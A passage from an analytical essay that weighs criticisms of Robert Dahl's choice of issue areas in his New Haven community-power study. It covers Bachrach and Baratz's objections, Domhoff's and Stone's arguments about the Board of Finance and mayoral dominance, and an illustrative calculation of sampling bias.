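A pluralist can concede all of this and still defend the criteria, because Polsby published them and other people can use them to challenge his choices. Someone who thinks the table above ranks education too high can say which entry is wrong and why. If a researcher reports only that informants considered education important, readers have much less to dispute. The pluralists' opponents Bachrach and Baratz drew a sharper line, counting an issue as important only if it challenged a community's dominant values or established rules, but a researcher who uses their standard still has to judge what counts as a challenge.

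This is a good defense of the criteria as a tool for later research. A team could publish its candidate areas, ranks and weights before starting work, then report whether different weights would change its choice. The defense is weaker for the New Haven study, because its team published no such scores. A critic can still score the areas independently. On the illustrative ranks, the criteria support choosing redevelopment most strongly, education less strongly, and nominations only if the critic counts what officeholders do after they win.

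## The objection that business leaders had little at stake in two of the areas

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz attacked the choice of areas in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), published a year after *Who Governs?*. They agreed with the pluralists that the evidence for rule by an elite was poor, and, as Stone (2006) notes, they did not defend Hunter's reputational method. But they thought the pluralists' own method and assumptions also fixed the answer in advance. In their view, Dahl could have expected to find few Notables in the schools or in nominations, however powerful the Notables were.

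### The case from Dahl's own book

Dahl reported that many Notables lived in the suburbs, and only residents could hold city office. According to Domhoff, both parties had a similar rule for their own leaders. A New Haven bank president who lived outside the city therefore could not run for mayor or lead a party, even if he had influence over the people who did.

Families in the suburbs could also use the public schools there. Dahl wrote that among the Notables who lived in New Haven, most of the Social Notables and many of the Economic Notables sent their children to private schools, so their interest in the public schools was "ordinarily rather slight."

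Dahl nevertheless treated the Notables' absence from school decisions and nominations as evidence that they had little influence. Bachrach and Baratz thought a lack of interest explained the absence more easily. The Notables would be missing from school politics whether they were weak or were strong but didn't care about the schools, so their absence doesn't show which was true.

Dahl's 1958 test supports the same conclusion, because it requires cases where the supposed elite wants one outcome and other groups want another. If someone doesn't care who becomes school superintendent, other groups have no preference of his to defeat, so the appointment can't count for or against his power. On a strict reading of the test, only redevelopment can provide evidence about the Notables, not schools or nominations.

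The participation figures fit this account, since Notables were more heavily represented where they had property at stake. Dahl found no Economic Notables and only a handful of Social Notables in the eight school decisions. Domhoff reports that Dahl found Notables were only 10 percent of the participants in redevelopment, but that this was 27 times as many as chance would predict.

Many of the business leaders sat on the Citizens Action Commission, an advisory body that never vetoed Mayor Lee's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that it might equally have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would dislike, since Dahl himself had praised Lee's skill at judging what the commission would accept. Wolfinger replied that the lack of vetoes was only one piece of Dahl's evidence about redevelopment, and that by the early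 1960s the commission was known locally to be under the mayor's control. That reputation slightly supports Dahl's view, but the lack of vetoes is consistent with both explanations.

### Residents, donors and nominations

Wolfinger also pointed out that not all of the elite had left town, since about a third of the Notables lived in New Haven. Dahl's two lists contain 445 different people, so residence rules would not have kept roughly 150 of them out of office. Their absence from party leadership still needs an explanation other than private schooling.

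A residence requirement also does little to prevent the covert rule that Dahl was testing for. A suburban banker who can't run for mayor can still pay for the campaign of someone who can. Domhoff says that Notables took part indirectly in this way, through campaign finance and talks with the mayor. If they spent money to influence who held office, they probably had a stake in the outcome, which makes nominations a better test of their power than Bachrach and Baratz allowed. The objection is therefore weaker for nominations than for schools.

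Domhoff also objects that nominations aren't a policy issue. He calls them a procedural device for deciding who will hold which positions, as distinct from a conflict over what the government will do. He argues that to make nominations relevant, Dahl would have had to show that they changed policy in ways that mattered to business. Domhoff sees no evidence that it made any difference who won a nomination, especially since business had access to the Democratic mayor anyway.

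His two conditions are reasonable. If both contenders for a nomination would have set the same tax rate and cleared the same blocks, a businessman could ignore the contest without giving up any influence over taxes or land. If one of them meant to raise taxes sharply, the businessman's failure to stop him would be good evidence about business power. To tell these cases apart, Dahl would have needed to know what the contenders planned to do, which a record of who backed whom does not show.

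Calling nominations a procedure doesn't settle whether business leaders had a stake in them, though, because procedures can matter a great deal to the people who control them. Bachrach and Baratz stressed this point and wanted researchers to ask which groups the rules helped and which they hurt. The rules for choosing candidates are an obvious place to start. In New Haven, the residence requirement shut out a large part of the local business elite.

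### The Board of Finance

The objection is most specific about the school budget. Notables who didn't care what happened in the classroom could still care what schools cost, since schools took between a quarter and a third of the city's spending. Dahl says in *Who Governs?*, in a passage Bachrach and Baratz quote, that the Economic Notables' main aim in city policy was to oppose tax increases, which led them to oppose spending on anything beyond minimal traditional services. He says their two most effective weapons were ordinarily the mayor and the Board of Finance. Mayors appointed businessmen to the Board because their presence gave other businessmen confidence in the city's finances.

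Dahl had therefore identified a body through which business could limit school spending, yet his study of education did not include its decisions. Bachrach and Baratz noted that he discussed past changes in tax rates and assessments in general terms, but not what the Board had decided or how its decisions affected the schools.

Domhoff explains why those decisions could have mattered. The Board, whose members came overwhelmingly from business, recommended a tax rate that the elected aldermen could raise but not lower. It also prepared spending estimates for each department, which the aldermen could cut but not raise. These spending limits helped taxpayers who wanted to pay less, because aldermen had little reason to raise taxes above the minimum for money that no department could spend.

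Domhoff concludes from this that business had a "hammerlock" on the schools and that Lee could do nothing for the schools without its approval. His evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because it covers only who sat on the Board and what the law let it do. The mayor appointed the members, so they may have restrained him or followed him. Dahl was more guarded. He thought the Notables got their way most easily under a strong mayor who agreed with them, or under a weak mayor if the Board was on their side. His remark leaves open what happened when a strong mayor disagreed with the Board.

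In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz warned against treating possession of the instruments of power as possession of power itself. The warning applies here because a majority on the Board of Finance is such an instrument. To learn whether business used it, a researcher would have to find years in which the school board asked for more than the Board of Finance allowed, and establish what Lee wanted, which members resisted and what the schools went without.

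Dahl's team could have done this with its usual methods, starting with one of its eight education cases, which concerned proposals to spend more on school libraries. Other cases concerned an eye-testing program, a program on juvenile delinquency and the procedure for promoting teachers, which Domhoff dismisses as minor matters of no concern to the city's power structure. He is probably right that few bankers had views on eye tests, but large property owners had a stake in the total school budget. If the city taxed all real property at one rate, the fifty largest owners, with about a third of the assessed value, would have paid about $33,000 of every extra $100,000 raised from real property for the schools.

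This also changes how to read Wolfinger's reply about the Economic Notables' property in the city. Property owners had a stake in the schools mainly through their tax bills, so the reply is a reason to study the Board of Finance but does little to defend the choice of cases about teachers and pupils.

Part of the difficulty comes from dividing a city's business by service. A body that controls money affects schools, streets and police at once, but a researcher who studies each service separately may never examine that body. Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 article gives a national example, the chairman of the House Committee on Ways and Means, whose power was mainly over fiscal affairs but affected a vast number of people. New Haven's Board of Finance may have had similar power on a smaller scale, or it may have done what the mayor told it.

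### Importance as a challenge

Bachrach and Baratz thought that Dahl's requirement of open disagreement admitted too many issues, because groups also disagree about trivial things. They proposed that researchers first study the *mobilization of bias*, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's term for the values, rules and institutions that let some conflicts into politics and keep others out. An issue would then be important if it challenged the community's dominant values or its established rules. In *Power and Poverty* (1970) they worded the test differently, counting an issue as important if it threatened the resources of the people who currently control policy.

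They started with the bias because people in power may be able to confine politics to "safe" issues, a practice they called nondecision-making. If that has happened in a city, the disputes in its newspapers are the safe ones, and a researcher who studies them will see many groups competing over matters that the most powerful group is happy to leave to others.

In New Haven, their definition would have excluded the eye tests. It would have led researchers to study a proposal to let the aldermen raise the Board of Finance's estimates, or to have voters elect the Board. Either change could have weakened business control over spending, if business had such control, so how such a proposal succeeded or failed would have been informative.

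The 1970 version requires a researcher to know who controls policy before choosing the issues, but the study was supposed to find that out. For example, a proposal might move several hundred city jobs from the parties' control to a civil service. A researcher who believes that party leaders run New Haven would call this a key issue, because jobs help keep those leaders in power. One who believes that bankers run New Haven would call it unimportant, because the bankers lose nothing by it. The two would give the opposite answers about a reassessment that raises the valuations of downtown buildings. Each would therefore study the issues that threaten the group they already suspected.

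The 1962 version avoids some of this. A city's formal rules are on record, so anyone can learn what the aldermen may do to a spending estimate without first deciding who runs the city. Dominant values are harder to use. Many ordinary homeowners presumably disliked tax increases as much as the banks did, so a low tax rate could be a dominant value in New Haven without showing that business was the dominant group.

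### Two charges of circularity

Bachrach and Baratz accused Polsby of a similar mistake. In 1960 he had told researchers to study issues that people generally agree are significant. They objected that he assumed a community's significant issues are out in the open, which was the point in dispute, and that he treated anything reputed to be an issue as one. Even if somebody had kept every serious dispute out of politics, a researcher following his rule would find something to study, watch several groups compete over it and report pluralism. They pointed to Polsby's remark that pluralists' expectations "have seldom been disappointed."

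Bachrach and Baratz extended the argument in 1963. They wrote that researchers who credit everyone who takes part in a decision with some power will find power widely spread wherever they look. A farmer who sells a thousandth of a percent of the country's wheat has some effect on its price, but nothing like the effect General Motors has on the price of cars. This is a good criticism of counting participants, but it applies less to Dahl, who counted successful proposals and vetoes.

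Polsby's rule can leave out important issues, but it doesn't determine who will win on the issues that remain. Richard Merelman, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), a defense of the pluralists, pointed out that not everyone who studies decisions reaches pluralist conclusions. But he accepted the finding of John Walton's review that researchers who study decisions tend to report pluralism, while those who study reputations for power tend to report elites. He thought differences among the places they studied explained only part of this pattern.

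Bachrach and Baratz's definition doesn't guarantee a result either. A researcher can pick issues that threaten a suspected elite, watch the elite lose and conclude that the suspicion was wrong. The problem is that if no challenge turns up, the researcher can say that the elite suppressed it. Jan Deutsch, a legal scholar who took up their argument in 1968, went further and reasoned that an elite will probably be indifferent to the outcome of particular decisions as long as the community's agenda benefits it. On that view, an elite's victories, its lack of interest and the absence of challenges are all consistent with its rule. An open defeat might be evidence against its rule, but a believer could always say that the issue had not really threatened the elite.

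The charge against Polsby is fair, but the fault in his rule is easier to correct than the fault in the other approach. Researchers who suspect that he missed an issue can add it to the list and see who prevails. To make the other approach testable, they would have to name the suspected elite and say beforehand what evidence would show that it lacked power. *Two Faces of Power* doesn't specify any such evidence for New Haven.

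### What Merelman and Wolfinger replied

Merelman called Bachrach, Baratz and their allies "neo-elitists" and pressed them on what could prove them wrong. He also thought they exaggerated how freely leaders can act, since studies show that leaders conform to the values of the groups they lead.

Both sides used the same example, a rural town called Springdale that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman described in *Small Town in Mass Society*. Bachrach and Baratz recommended the book as a perceptive study of the mobilization of bias. Merelman pointed out that even Springdale's small and insular elite could not always keep its members in agreement. Wolfinger pointed to the town's Community Club, whose members pushed the village board to act. When a measure had enough backing, the board gave way to keep the measure's supporters from running rival candidates. The board was anticipating what others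 would do, as Bachrach and Baratz had supposed Lee did with business.

Merelman suggested that if officials defer to a group because they fear its reaction, a researcher should look for past and present displays of the group's power, since officials can best predict its reaction from what it has done before. For New Haven, this would mean looking for an earlier mayor who crossed the businessmen on the Board of Finance and suffered for it. The suggestion is useful, but a study whose school cases begin in 1953 could easily miss a fight in the 1930s that made officials afraid to cross them.

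Wolfinger thought that research on nondecisions made unrealistic assumptions about political life. He also doubted the evidence, and Bachrach and Baratz gave his doubts some support in *Power and Poverty*, their book on Baltimore. They conceded that direct questions would not help much, because the people involved might not know what had happened or might want to hide it. They advised researchers to study everyone's political and social views beforehand, but Wolfinger found no results of such a study in the book.

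He was also scornful of how far they had stretched the idea. Their 1970 definition of a nondecision covered any decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, which Wolfinger read as including every time a decision-maker wins. Their Baltimore examples included both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. They even counted a business association's support for racial integration, arguing that it deepened the split between middle-class and militant Black residents. If all of these are nondecisions, it is hard to describe a city that would have none.

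These are serious problems for anyone who wants to measure suppressed issues, but they don't make the schools a valid test of the Notables' power. The objection to the schools relies only on Dahl's statement that the Notables had little interest in them and his own rule that a test requires a conflict of preferences. The Board of Finance also made ordinary decisions that Wolfinger could have studied with the methods he preferred.

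### Staying out of the schools as a finding

A pluralist can also accept that the Notables didn't care about the schools and still treat their absence as a finding. Public education was the city's most expensive service and affected thousands of families. If the Notables left the schools to the mayor, his appointees and school officials, then those people ran public education, and the claim that business ran the whole city is wrong about a large part of city government.

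Bachrach and Baratz's own account of power supports this reply. They too limited power by its scope. Their example was a traffic policeman, who has power over a citizen as a motorist and perhaps in no other respect. They also said that A has power over B only if the two want different things and B complies because he fears what A will do. A banker who has no wishes about the curriculum doesn't have power over it in this sense.

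A business leader who doesn't care about an issue might still be able to get his way if he started to. Unused capacity of this kind exists in many settings, but a researcher can't assume it from wealth alone. In Middletown, Robert and Helen Lynd's name for Muncie, Indiana, one very wealthy family took no part in civic affairs, and Wolfinger cites the family as a reason not to assume that the rich must be running things. The best evidence of unused capacity is what happens when business leaders do care, which for New Haven's schools means decisions about the budget.

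The reply therefore holds for how the schools spent their money, but leaves open who decided how much they got. It also can't support everything Dahl said about the Notables. He granted in *Who Governs?* that they influenced certain important decisions. But in a passage that Domhoff quotes, he also claimed that almost anything one might say about the Economic Notables' influence applied equally to half a dozen other groups. To compare groups in this way, he needed cases in which each of them wanted something and tried to get it. For the Economic Notables, he needed to look at redevelopment and the Board of Finance, but of the two he reconstructed decisions only in redevelopment.

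## The charge that the mayor already dominated the areas chosen

Redevelopment gave the Notables their best reason to take part in city politics, but by the late 1950s it was also the program Mayor Lee controlled most firmly. This is the basis of another charge against Dahl's selection, that a study of the chosen areas was bound to find the mayor at the center, whatever was happening elsewhere in New Haven, because city hall either held formal authority in those areas or had just taken the lead in them.

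The charge attributes Dahl's result to both the mayor's legal powers and Lee's recent success at the time of the study. If the legal powers explain the result, researchers studying the same areas ten years earlier should also have found a dominant mayor, but if Lee's success explains it, they should have found other people in charge. Dahl's own history of the three areas helps to distinguish these explanations.

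### What Domhoff and Stone say

Domhoff writes that Lee and his appointees controlled redevelopment almost completely by 1957, when Dahl began the study. His main concern is the witnesses. Lee's people gave little credit to the business leaders and Republicans who had worked on the program a few years before, and Domhoff thinks Dahl accepted their account and didn't interview widely enough to correct it. He makes this point only about redevelopment. His complaints about the other two issues are that business controlled the schools' money and that it hardly mattered who won a nomination.

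Domhoff also calls the choice of issues completely arbitrary. He says Dahl went by how visible and important an issue seemed in the city as a whole, instead of asking business leaders and other knowledgeable people which issues mattered, as Hunter had. Newspapers and magazines were covering redevelopment heavily while Dahl was planning the study. Choosing issues by their publicity will probably favor a mayor more than an arbitrary choice would, because mayors seek publicity for the programs they run.

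Research on how coalitions govern cities gives a deeper reason to expect the mayor at the center. Stone (1993), in *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern*, argues that redevelopment got high priority in New Haven because the groups behind it could carry it out. They had ample resources, and the mayor controlled the parts of government they needed. Only a few powerful people had to agree, and the program produced plenty of jobs and contracts to reward supporters. Stone thinks school reform lacks such rewards.

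Stone's argument implies a problem for anyone who chooses cases by size, though he does not accuse Dahl of drawing a biased sample. If a city's large programs tend to be the ones that the mayor and his allies can carry out, a researcher who chooses the largest program will tend to choose the mayor's greatest success. This can happen even if the researcher chooses the program without knowing who prevailed in it.

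Dahl's account of redevelopment fits this pattern closely. He chose redevelopment largely because it involved so much money, and he attributed the program's size to the skill of Lee and his aides. If he was right, choosing by size meant choosing an area in which the mayor had done unusually well. Domhoff gives the credit almost entirely to Yale. He reports that by 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 per resident in renewal grants, compared with $453 in Newark and $409 in Boston, and that Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee, had sat on the Senate's urban renewal committee. If Domhoff is right, choosing by size favored an area in which Yale had been unusually effective. On either explanation, the program's size was partly a result of somebody's power, so it was a poor basis for a neutral sample.

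The mayor's office is also prominent in the historical chapters of Dahl's book. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Stone says that Dahl assumed one could track how power moved over time by looking at who won mayoral elections. The shift Dahl described from patricians to popular politicians is good evidence about who became mayor. But if wealthy families kept some of their power after they stopped running for office, a history of who held the office would miss it.

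Dahl's access to informants could have made the mayor seem even more prominent. *Democracy's Power Structure* notes that Dahl was a respected Yale professor and that Lee had once worked for Yale, which gave Dahl unusual access to the influential people in city government. The reviewer did not think this invalidated the findings. This problem is separate from the choice of areas, because good access to one side can distort a researcher's view of any area, even a well-chosen one.

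### Redevelopment

Lee took office in 1954, when the renewal program was at a standstill. According to Stone, he set up the redevelopment agency as an independent body that answered to him and not to the Board of Aldermen, the city's elected council. He could do this because federal and foundation grants paid for most of the agency's work. A council can usually restrain a mayor by withholding money, but the aldermen controlled little of the agency's funding, and Stone describes them as largely frozen out.

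Lee also had strong allies, whom he called "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven." He said their strength came from wealth, industry, banks, labor and the intellectual community. Wolfinger listed four advantages behind the Church Street project, a major part of the program: the Lee administration's technical skill, its talent for public relations, Lee's control of his government and party, and his alliance with businessmen and Yale. Legal authority accounts for only some of these advantages, since the alliance in particular depended on people Lee could not command.

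Other people and institutions could have stopped the program, and some had delayed it. Domhoff says it could not move forward until Congress changed the federal renewal law in 1954, Connecticut's highest court ruled on whether urban renewal was constitutional, and the state highway commission agreed to pay for a road. Lee could lobby over the law and the road, but he could not decide any of these matters. Later, a few dissident property owners and shopkeepers hampered developers from outside the city. Dahl wrote that Lee had to bargain endlessly with the Notables, small businessmen, developers, federal officials and voters.

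Voters elsewhere blocked such programs. Stone notes that in Kalamazoo, small property owners who were worried about taxes used a referendum to veto redevelopment. New Haven's program went ahead even though it displaced about a fifth of the city's population.

The charge is therefore strong for redevelopment after 1954, but weaker if it means that any mayor of New Haven would have dominated the program because of his office. Lee's Republican predecessor wanted to keep the Notables' support, yet on Dahl's account no redevelopment program got through while he was mayor. Dahl took the contrast as evidence of Lee's skill, but federal law changed in Lee's first year, so the two mayors faced different conditions. A comparison with other cities that came under the new law at the same time would better separate the mayor's effect from the law's.

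### Public education

The mayor's formal role in education was mainly to make appointments. He named members of the Board of Education and appointed the Board of Finance, which set limits on school spending. Domhoff reports that, with few exceptions, the people who prevailed in Dahl's eight school decisions held official positions in the school system. Lee and his appointees on the Board of Education were the most important.

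Part of this result follows from the choice of a public service. If a procedure for promoting teachers needs the school board's approval, somebody on the board will be involved in adopting it, whoever thought of it. Dahl's measure allowed for this to some extent, since a parents' group that brought a plan to the board and got it adopted could have counted as influential. The finding that outsiders seldom did so is informative, but it would be more surprising in a field where they could act without the board's agreement.

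The mayor's measured influence also depends on how a researcher credits the work of his appointees. A mayor can choose people who share his views, but they may then act on their own judgment. Suppose, using invented figures rather than Dahl's, that Lee had initiated two of the eight school decisions, his appointees had initiated four without consulting him, and other people had initiated the remaining two. Lee would have led in 25 percent of the decisions if the researcher counted only his own proposals, and in 75 percent if the researcher also counted those of his appointees. A statement that "Lee and his appointees" led in education therefore leaves the mayor's own influence uncertain.

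The dates help distinguish Lee's own influence from the power of the mayor's office. Dahl found that before 1953, education and redevelopment were separate spheres of influence. Under this pattern, as *Who Governs?* describes it, each area has its own top leaders, who communicate little as long as their policies don't conflict. They share a strong presumption in favor of the status quo and settle disagreements by bargaining among themselves rather than appealing to the public. A mayor who accepted this arrangement would have left the schools largely to the people who ran them.

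If Dahl was right about these earlier years, the mayor's formal powers alone did not put him at the center of education. Lee appears to have made fuller use of powers that his predecessors also had. But the eight decisions begin in 1953, so they can't show this change without Dahl's more general account of the years before Lee.

### Nominations and elections

The charge is weakest for nominations. Dahl found that leaders within the two parties chose the candidates for mayor. City hall had no formal authority over the choice. Lee had no say in whom the Republicans nominated, so at most he could have controlled nominations in his own party.

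Wolfinger counted control of his party among Lee's advantages, and according to Stone, redevelopment fit the party organization's need for patronage, the jobs and favors it could give supporters. A mayor with patronage to offer can expect some deference when his party picks its candidates. A study of Democratic nominations alone might well have found Lee among the most influential people.

Dahl studied both parties and described what he found as rival sovereignties fighting it out. In *Who Governs?* he explains that rulers of separate domains can leave one another alone if one can gain without the others losing anything. Two competitive parties can't do this, because only one of them can hold each office. They have to settle the contest by election, which gives both a reason to appeal to the public.

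This pattern also limits what Lee's dominance in redevelopment and education could mean. He had to keep winning elections to keep his place in both areas, and a loss would have removed him from the center of both at once. He could not control whom the other party nominated. Dahl treated the elections of 1945 and 1955 as critical because leaders often read such results as approval of a line of policy, or at least as acquiescence in it.

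Studying the three areas would therefore not necessarily show the mayor at the center of all of them. Dahl had written that the pattern in nominations might differ from the pattern in education and redevelopment. Half the leaders in nominations were trying to defeat the mayor, so someone who wanted to exaggerate his power would not have picked that area.

### The charter revision and the metal houses

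Dahl also described events outside the three areas, including a clear defeat for Lee. In 1958 the mayor tried to extend his authority through a new city charter, and voters rejected it even though his redevelopment program was by then a national model. Stone cites the failure as evidence that old and new forms of government coexisted in New Haven, with the mayor strong in redevelopment but greatly constrained over wide areas of city government.

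The charter revision is a useful test because it concerned the rules themselves. Bachrach and Baratz wanted researchers to treat challenges to established rules as important issues, and by that standard the revision was more important than an eye-testing program in the schools. Dahl's main standard, public money, led him to the mayor's largest success, but it would have missed the charter revision, the mayor's clearest failure, because rewriting a charter costs a city very little. Yet a charter can determine who controls the spending on all of a city's programs.

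The timing of the attempted charter revision also bears on the claim about legal powers. Because the revision failed, Lee had to keep working under a charter he wanted to replace. He had built his position in redevelopment under that charter, with outside grants and an agency the aldermen did not control. In areas where he lacked such substitutes for formal authority, he had less reason to expect the same success.

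The other case, a dispute over metal houses, is weaker evidence about Lee. In 1953, residents who ordinarily took little part in politics organized against a plan to put up the houses in their neighborhood and stopped it. Lee took office the following year, so the outcome was not a defeat for him. It was a defeat for his predecessor only if that mayor had wanted the houses built.

The dispute shows that ordinary residents could sometimes win on a question of land use without holding office or having a mayor to lead them. It doesn't show that they could have won against a mayor who was determined to proceed. The many people whom redevelopment displaced after 1954 also lived in the way of a building plan, but that plan had federal money and the support of a mayor and much of the business community.

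Dahl deserves credit for reporting both cases, since they make the mayor look less dominant. But two cases are too few to estimate how often the mayor succeeded outside the chosen areas, and they may have been memorable partly because they were unusual.

### How the choice could distort the mayor's record

To see how large the distortion could be, suppose a city has 100 issues in a given period. City hall leads in 20 of them, meaning it has the legal authority or makes the first proposal. Other people lead in the remaining 80.

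| Issues | Number | Mayor prevails | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City hall leads | 20 | 16 | 80 percent |
| Others lead | 80 | 16 | 20 percent |
| Whole city | 100 | 32 | 32 percent |

The mayor prevails on 32 percent of the city's issues. A team that draws its cases only from the 20 issues that city hall leads should expect to find him prevailing on 80 percent of them. Even if every case was accurate and every interviewee was honest, the team would overstate his success in the city by 48 percentage points.

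Studying more cases from the same 20 issues would not help. A team that studied five of them could, by luck, find the mayor prevailing in anywhere from one to five. With ten, the number could range from six to ten, and with all 20 it would be exactly 16. Studying all 20 removes the effect of luck, but the team would then be certain of a figure that is badly wrong for the city, even though it is accurate for these issues.

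Likewise, studying more New Haven cases about schools or urban renewal would not show how often Lee got his way on police practices or property assessments.

A few issues from outside the group would help much more. Suppose the team studies ten issues that city hall leads and ten that it doesn't, and finds that the mayor prevails in eight of the first ten and two of the second. The simple average, 50 percent, is still too high because it weights the two groups equally, although the second is four times as large. If there are 20 issues in the first group and 80 in the second, applying each rate to its whole group gives 16 wins from each, or the correct 32 percent overall. To make this correction, the team needs to know roughly how many issues belong in each group, which might be the hardest thing to find out in a real city.

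Dahl's choice was less one-sided than the example, because it included nominations. If two of the three areas resembled the issues that city hall leads, the third resembled the rest, and the team weighted all three equally, the expected rate would be 60 percent. That is closer than 80 percent to the rate for the whole city, but still nearly double it.

The distortion can be larger for people other than the mayor. Suppose that business prevails in one of the 20 issues that city hall leads and in 30 of the other 80. Its rate for the whole city is 31 percent, almost the same as the mayor's. A sample from the first group alone would show the mayor prevailing 16 times as often as business, and readers would wrongly conclude that business had little power in the city.

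These results depend on the assumption that the mayor does worse outside the areas that city hall leads. If he prevailed in 80 percent of all 100 issues, the narrow sample would give the right answer. So to prove bias, critics need evidence that he was weaker elsewhere, not just that he was strong in the chosen areas. The charter revision and Stone's description of a mayor constrained in much of city government both provide some evidence, but neither gives his success rate there.

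Critics also have to identify the areas city hall leads by some test other than who won. If they call an area "mayor-dominated" because the mayor usually got his way there, anyone who studies it will find a successful mayor, and the charge is true by definition. Legal powers, appointments and sources of money are better signs, because a researcher can establish them before studying any decision.

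A bias toward areas that Mayor Lee dominated would help Dahl's claim that politicians, rather than businessmen, took the lead, but it would hurt his claim that New Haven had different leaders in different areas. Lee would keep appearing at the top, which would make influence look more concentrated than it was. A sample with fewer of his areas would probably have shown more leaders. Critics who think the mayor was too prominent in the study may therefore have reason to think influence was more divided than Dahl found, rather than that businessmen ran the city.

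### Why a study of government might start there

At the start of *Who Governs?*, Dahl asks whether unequal citizens must also be unequal in their capacity to influence "the decisions of their various governments." A factory closing or a bank refusing a loan may affect a city severely, but neither is a decision of its government. A researcher who wants to know who governs can reasonably begin with what the government does, and the size of a public budget is a sensible guide to that. As one would expect, this guide leads to areas in which public officials are important.

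Stone disputes the boundary, arguing that public office by itself lets officials do relatively little, especially if they want to start something new, because they need money, skills and cooperation that private organizations control. On this view, researchers who begin with public programs should still ask what the mayor had to offer his partners and which programs he never proposed because he couldn't find partners for them. This is a good reason to widen the study of redevelopment, but it doesn't make redevelopment the wrong place to start.

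Money aside, researchers also had reason to study areas in which the mayor had formal authority, because those areas could show whether he led other people or acted as their agent. Dahl complained that most theories of democracy left little room for the politician, whom they treated as an agent of the voters, the parties, interest groups or an elite. He contrasted them with an older view, which he traced to Machiavelli, that a skillful leader can make other people his agents. Researchers can test whether a mayor is really in charge or merely a front for businessmen only in areas where he appears to be in charge.

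The test requires researchers to examine who influenced the mayor as well as what he did. Domhoff agrees that Lee and his aides were very important in carrying out redevelopment, and that most of the top business leaders played little part in the end. But he cites archives to argue that downtown business and Yale had backed the program earlier and more intensely than anyone else, and he thinks Lee was "carrying water" for them. Someone can manage every stage of a program while other people set its goals. Under Dahl's measure of influence, Lee would get credit for each proposal he initiated, even if he had chosen it because he already knew what his partners wanted.

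Dahl's evidence supports the conclusion that the mayor led in redevelopment and education once Lee was in office, at least in that Lee and his appointees initiated policies and got them adopted. It doesn't support the same conclusion about nominations, where Dahl found rival parties. To conclude that the mayor led in the city as a whole, Dahl would also have needed evidence about how Lee fared on matters that city hall had neither started nor paid for.

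The evidence for an "executive-centered coalition" was narrower than the term can suggest. It implies a mayor who held most of the city's public life together, but Dahl treated nominations separately, as a contest between rival parties, so Lee could hold together only two of the three areas. Two is the minimum needed to show any coordination between areas, and one of them was a program that Lee had largely freed from the aldermen's control.

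## Whether other issues, or more of them, give a different answer

Dahl found a mayor at the center of two areas and rival parties in the third. In other areas, he might have found bankers in charge, or neighborhood groups, or nobody in particular. Repeating the study on other New Haven decisions from the same years would test this directly, but few of the witnesses can still be alive. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the history of the matters Dahl's team left out, studies of other places that covered more issues, and comparisons across the literature on community power.

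A dispute that filled New Haven's newspapers in 1967 may not have been public ten years earlier, and Dahl can't be faulted for missing it then. It is fairer to judge each omission by whether an attentive reader of the city's newspapers and minutes between 1955 and 1959 would have known that people disagreed about the issue.

### Displacement and race

New Haven razed its Oak Street neighborhood in 1957, the year Dahl began his study, as the first stage of the renewal program. Mother Jones (2000) describes the neighborhood as one of the city's densest and poorest. Most of its families were Italian or Jewish, but Black, Polish, Greek and other newcomers also found cheap rooms there. The mayor called it "a hard core of cancer which had to be removed." Anyone reading the news would have known that the city was forcing people out of their homes. Displacement was part of redevelopment, which Dahl's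 team was already studying, so they could have examined it without adding a fourth issue.

In *Aseptic Neutrality*, an early attack on Dahl from the left, Petras (1970) complained that Dahl never properly worked out who lost their homes, what rents they paid afterward, which businesses suffered and who profited. Petras found only scattered references to "several hundred slum dwellers" and "a handful of small businessmen" who had suffered directly. Stone's figure for the whole program, about a fifth of the city's population, would be roughly 32,000 people. The program continued long after Dahl's fieldwork, which probably explains part of the gap.

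A fuller account of displacement bears more on Dahl's claim that hardly anyone in New Haven lacked political resources altogether than on whether the Notables ruled the city, which it would not have shown. A tenant on Oak Street had little money and low social standing, and voting did not save his building. If the same people also did badly over schools, jobs and public housing, then inequality was cumulative at the bottom of New Haven, even if different people had come to hold money, status and office at the top. Dahl's lists of Notables could not show this, because he drew them up to test a theory about the people at the top. A researcher would still have needed to ask the tenants what they wanted, since some may have been glad to leave a cold-water flat.

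Race is a harder case, because the main disputes over integration came after the fieldwork. But racial discrimination in housing was already a political issue in the region, and New York City banned it in much private housing in 1957. Although New York was far larger and had different politics, its law shows that a researcher at the time could have asked why New Haven had no similar fight.

Dahl expected Black residents to follow roughly the path of the Irish and Italians before them, with government jobs making up for the factory jobs that earlier groups had found, according to an American Prospect column on rereading the book. The column calls race the most striking limit of his pluralism. As evidence, it says the city has elected only one Black mayor, but New Haven elected a second in 2013. The column's broader point, that racial disadvantages reinforce one another, doesn't depend on the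 number of Black mayors. That point is also a criticism of Dahl's forecast, and studying different issues would have improved the forecast only if it had led him to look at what was keeping Black residents from following that path.

Norman and Susan Fainstein, in their 1983 work on New Haven and other cities, give a reason to worry about the dates of a study as much as the issues it covers. They describe a period when officials directed large projects with little effective opposition, followed from the mid-1960s by one in which protest forced concessions. On their account, a team that studied redevelopment and education in 1967 would have met organized opponents who were much less visible in 1958. It might have found more groups with influence than Dahl did, and more people with serious grievances.

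### Taxes, police and jobs

Dahl, Polsby and Wolfinger could have chosen taxation without hindsight, because the city set a tax rate every year. The Notables opposed tax increases, so of the issues left out, taxation was also the most likely to show them winning.

The case for including policing is weaker. After the riot of August 1967, no study of New Haven's politics could have left out the police, but evidence of an organized public dispute over them in 1955–59 is much thinner. Recent research could also mislead here. In the Niskanen Center's podcast *How Rich White Residents and Interest Groups Rule Local Politics* (2020), Sarah Anzia reports that police unions and chambers of commerce influence local policy across the board. But Connecticut gave municipal employees bargaining rights only in 1965, so a police union in Dahl's New Haven would have been a different kind of organization.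 People may well have had grievances against the police in 1957 that never reached a public body, and a researcher would have had to look for them in complaints and interviews.

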